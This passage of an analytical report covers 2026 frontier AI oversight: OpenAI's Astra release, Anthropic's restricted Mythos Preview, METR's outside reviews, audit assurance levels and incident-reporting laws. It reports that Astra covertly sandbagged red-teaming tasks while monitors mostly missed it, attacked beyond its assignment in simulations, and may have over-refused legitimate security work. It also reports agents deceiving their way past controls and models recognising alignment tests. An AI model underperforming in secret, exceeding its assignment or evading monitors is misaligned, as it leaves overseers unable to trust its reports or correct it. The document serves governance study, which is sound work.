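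OpenAI's defence is that Astra is better aligned than Sol, which customers were already using. It also restricted Astra's most dangerous functions and added monitoring. If Astra were only as capable as Sol, replacing Sol with it would probably have reduced the risk. But Astra can do more damage. If it misbehaved half as often as Sol but each incident caused three times as much harm, the expected harm would rise by half. OpenAI's comparison of how often the two models misbehave is therefore not enough to show whether replacing Sol reduces the risk without an estimate of how serious the incidents would be.

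Delaying the release would also have had a drawback, because attackers were already using other AI systems and defenders wanted Astra to help them find flaws first. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a less convincing one for a general release on 3 September, because the public version blocked much of the work that security specialists needed.

### What OpenAI and others learned after the release

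On 9 September, OpenAI revised its safety report to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training Astra and how the test based on the Hugging Face breach related to that training. OpenAI also added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Readers on launch day had seen the encouraging results without this fuller explanation.

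Later that month, AISI published its finding that, in simulations, Astra attacked outside its assignment more often than older OpenAI models did. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the safety report on a new use of Astra, always-on agents called "dots". An agent that works continuously has more chances to make a serious mistake than a chatbot that someone consults occasionally, so evidence from the original launch covers this use less well.

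In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. OpenAI had concluded in September that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The November finding makes it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it could in September, that Astra has hidden its underperformance only when told to.

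OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many requests for help with hacking, and that training may also have made it more reluctant to help with legitimate red-teaming. This would be less alarming than a model trying to undermine safety research. When a model refuses openly, researchers at least know the task is unfinished. If it makes a weak effort to break a safeguard without saying so, they may think the safeguard is stronger than it is.

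### Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

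Anthropic based the decision on what the model had already done. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to work overnight on finding a way to take control of a system, and had a complete working attack by morning.

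The company expected other developers to reach similar ability soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It had also discussed the model's abilities with US government officials. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing models of this kind more widely.

Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, had not required the restriction. The company acted on a danger that its formal process did not cover. But it could have released the model without breaking the policy, and the policy set no test for when to end the restriction.

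Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's evidence. Software makers could confirm flaws in their own products, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its simulated network attacks. Most of the flaws were still unfixed at the time of the announcement, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of them it published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from its private reports. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not changed it. A match proves that the report existed when Anthropic published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

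### Criticism of the restriction

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, questioned how exceptional Mythos was. It gave small, inexpensive models the relevant pieces of code, and they recognised some of the same flaws. If such models can do this, keeping Mythos from the public protects less than it seems to. However, AISLE had already narrowed the search for them, and much of the work is in finding the right few lines among millions and then building an attack.

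The choice of partners was another problem. Starting with large companies makes sense because they can fix software that billions of people use. But smaller companies and volunteers also maintain important software, and Anthropic decided who would get the advantage. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which helped some of these smaller maintainers but did not give everyone access.

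The restriction was also hard to enforce. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Limiting a release to selected organisations reduces the risk of unauthorised access but doesn't remove it, because each organisation adds accounts and computers that someone might break into.

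Restricting which customers can use a model does little to protect against misalignment. When AISI's tests went wrong in July, Mythos 5, a later model, took nearly all of the unauthorised actions. AISI was a trusted tester with a good reason to use the model and no intention of attacking anyone.

### How access to Mythos changed

In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic now offered its strongest models to everyone as heavily filtered Fable models and to selected users as less restricted Mythos models.

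The arrangement remained in place after the US government's temporary shutdown of Fable 5, and Anthropic kept it for the 5.1 models in September. The company had first restricted a whole model and later restricted only particular uses of one, much as OpenAI did with Astra.

### The two decisions compared

| | Astra | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What led to action | A breach by other models, then signs that Astra might cross a published threshold | Flaws and working attacks that the model had produced |
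| What the company restricted | Some training and internal work, then advanced hacking help | Access to the whole model |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the larger run, and 27 days from first warning to release | About two months before a safer version reached the public |
| What outsiders could verify | Results from four outside testers, but not the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning | AISI's results and flaws that software makers confirmed, but not how Anthropic chose its partners |
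| Main costs | Delayed research, engineering work and blocked defensive work | Lost sales, free use for partners and no access for most defenders |

The costs are hard to compare because neither company has published a full figure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" and delays to research. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but this leaves out staff time, idle chips and delayed sales. Anthropic's $100 million offer was for use of its own model, so providing it probably cost the company less.

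Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that Astra may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Four months earlier, Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, but that model was already finished, whereas OpenAI also slowed Astra's development. Limiting access mainly prevents misuse, while stopping insecure training and internal work can prevent harm before a model has any customers.

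For a time, the companies also disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. On 14 August, it said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Axios called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

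OpenAI's written threshold made its decision easier to judge, because outsiders could compare what it did with what it had promised. But OpenAI still relied on its own judgment when it chose to act on a suspicion, interpreted the halt strictly and decided when its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic acted on hacking without any threshold, which suggests that the people in charge mattered at least as much as the policy. A written rule is most useful when those people would rather not stop, and neither case tested this much, since both companies chose to hold back.

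## Checking from outside that the process was followed

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model in 2026, and the public could not verify most of their reasons. An outsider checking such a decision can ask whether the company followed its own procedure, whether it was right about the risk, and whether it obeyed the law.

Whether a company followed its process, whether its model is safe and whether it obeyed the law are separate questions. Suppose Heron's developer promised to have testers attack its safeguards before release and to get two executives' signatures. An auditor who finds the test report and both signatures can confirm that the company kept its promise, but if the testers were beginners, the safeguards may still be weak. Another company might skip the signatures and still release a harmless model. A company could also keep its promises and release a safe model, then break the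 law by reporting an incident late.

Anthropic has its procedure and its conclusions reviewed separately. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to procedure, so Anthropic could pass it even if it had misjudged the danger. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports have the harder job of judging whether the conclusions are sound.

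### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report. Otherwise, Anthropic treats outside review as an experiment that it hopes to make a regular practice.

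Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic wants to avoid organisations whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

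Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't withhold a passage just because it is commercially sensitive. It can divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of the redactions. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

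The two executives approve the report before reviewers see it, so their criticism comes too late to affect the original decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

Another problem is that the duty depends on Anthropic's own finding on whether a model reaches the threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that it doesn't, no review is required unless the Trust asks for one, even though an outside opinion would be most useful in that case.

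### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the policy had rules for such reviews. In its first review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

In March, METR (2026) questioned the reasoning, including the alignment assessment, in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In both cases, METR reviewed planned changes to the report and expected Anthropic to publish them. The reviews therefore seem to have improved the written arguments, but they give little evidence about whether Anthropic changed how it built or used its models.

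The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and makes a layered case that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment, though it considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment were both hidden and pervasive.

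Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

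This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. Anthropic's policy expects a developer's early safety arguments to rely on what models can't do, and later ones to rely more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave. METR's doubts were about the evidence for these later arguments, which Anthropic will need for its next, more capable models.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that report would conclude. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples, since showing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it.

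METR described its review as relatively lightweight because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but Anthropic's policy doesn't allow a veto this strict for a full outside review. A right to veto is a problem even when a company doesn't use it, because the public can't tell whether the company has blocked other reviews.

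### More access and more redactions

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their publications but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

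That remaining power mattered in November, when METR published two assessments of automated research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

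With more access, METR could make a better-informed judgement, but readers had to rely more heavily on that judgement. The terms did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This is a useful minimum because readers then know which conclusions they can't check.

METR's other November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer and a careful reviewer can therefore agree that a model is safe enough but disagree about whether it has crossed a warning threshold.

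That review appeared 113 days after the date it covered. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A company can still use a slow review to correct its methods, but customers can't learn much from it about the model they are using when it comes out.

Outside scrutiny can also help before publication. Anthropic found the fourth hacking-test incident, which its own search had missed, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

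### Four levels of assurance

METR's lightweight October review and its later work inside Anthropic deserve different amounts of trust, but a press release could call both "independent assessment". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices by people with deep and secure access to private information.

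| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, with much of the information supplied by the company | Mainly whether claims about that system hold up, if the company's information is correct | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | More private information about the company as a whole | Whether its wider safety practices hold up, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
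| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Similar conclusions with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something important | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A review based only on a company's own report belongs near the bottom of this scale, since the reviewers have to trust that the report is accurate. METR's access since October looks closer to AAL-2. Neither would reliably expose a company determined to deceive its auditors.

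Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. They would look at training records, the use of computing power and the minutes of decisions, and interview staff. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when any of them stopped being true. If an auditor had approved Heron's sandbox, for example, that approval would lapse once the developer gave Heron a new route to the internet.

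They also propose a public body to supervise the auditors, similar to the American board that inspects the firms that audit public companies. It could set standards and withdraw accreditation from auditors that do poor work.

### What the laws require

American state laws and the EU's AI Act turn parts of this process into legal duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
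|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, also with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
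| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Power to order a withdrawal | None in the act | None in the act | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

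Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

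The RAISE Act likewise requires published safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two state laws, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health,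 rights, property or the environment.

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's is $300 million. A company could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, although a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

Only the EU law explicitly lets regulators take a model off the market. But the US government cut off access to Fable 5 in 2026, so American officials can sometimes act without one of these state laws. A clear legal power would still be better, because developers would know the grounds for a withdrawal and how to appeal.

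Future federal law could weaken the state acts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. He said it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal executive to block a model. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record and noted its support for SB 53.

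### What the checks can miss

A serious incident can fall outside a law's definition. California's definition covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control only when they lead to death or injury, and it separately covers catastrophic harm. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about each part of that condition. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, but the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and most of the agents used an unreleased research model.

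Internal models are a gap in company policies too. Anthropic's policy requires it to report on an internal model only if Anthropic itself judges the model significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. Its August report did cover an unreleased model, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Calvin also criticised Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework, which by his account has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The dispute matters because a company with a demanding voluntary policy and a looser legal one is legally bound mainly by the looser one.

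METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of checking at each public release. It had already piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Looking inside a company therefore doesn't inevitably lead to redactions as heavy as those in November, though research speed may be a more sensitive subject than safeguards.

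A check on procedure works well for faults that leave a record but can miss others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised down its earlier assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor comparing the promised classifier with the system's logs might have found that gap much sooner. But the auditor could confirm that staff ran every alignment test on schedule and still miss that the model recognised the tests.

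Few people have the expertise to judge the tests themselves, and many of the people who have it work for the developers. If each of the twelve developers with published safety policies needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 72 evaluators. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving Anthropic to join METR. Someone with that background knows where to look for problems, but may also have to judge the work of recent colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would reduce conflicts of interest but make the shortage of evaluators worse.

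*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit of people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who currently have such relationships, but don't mention past ones. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

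Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack the power to make a company act. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't tell its supervisor to leave. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to reconcile with its published work, since METR called one Anthropic report far from adequate and disputed the threshold finding in another section.

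### The case against heavier checks

Heavier checks would take time from the specialists who build safeguards. For example, an engineer might spend a week gathering records for an auditor instead of improving a classifier. Very large developers can spare the staff, but a smaller company might not be able to, which is one reason the state laws set a revenue threshold. A full audit of every minor update would also take far more work than it was worth, because most updates barely change the risk.

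A stronger objection is that evaluators with wide access could leak training methods to a competitor or details of weak safeguards to an attacker. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview got in through a contractor, so adding outside organisations does create new risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. This protects the secrets reasonably well, but the public has to trust those few auditors.

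Delay is easier to limit, because regular audits of the company wouldn't need to hold up each release. A developer could require a wait, such as 30 days for an outside review, only for models that cross its highest thresholds.

Checks could also become too rigid too early. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because the science of loss of control is young and companies don't make standard claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught their models to do well on those tests. An auditor who certified such scores would give the public false confidence. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can debate it openly and develop better standards.

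This objection applies mainly to audits that certify a model as safe. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of alignment to check whether a monitor was running, whether staff ignored an alert, or whether a company reported an incident on time. For now, reviewers who assess risk are more useful when they publish their doubts and describe the missing evidence than when they issue a pass or a fail.
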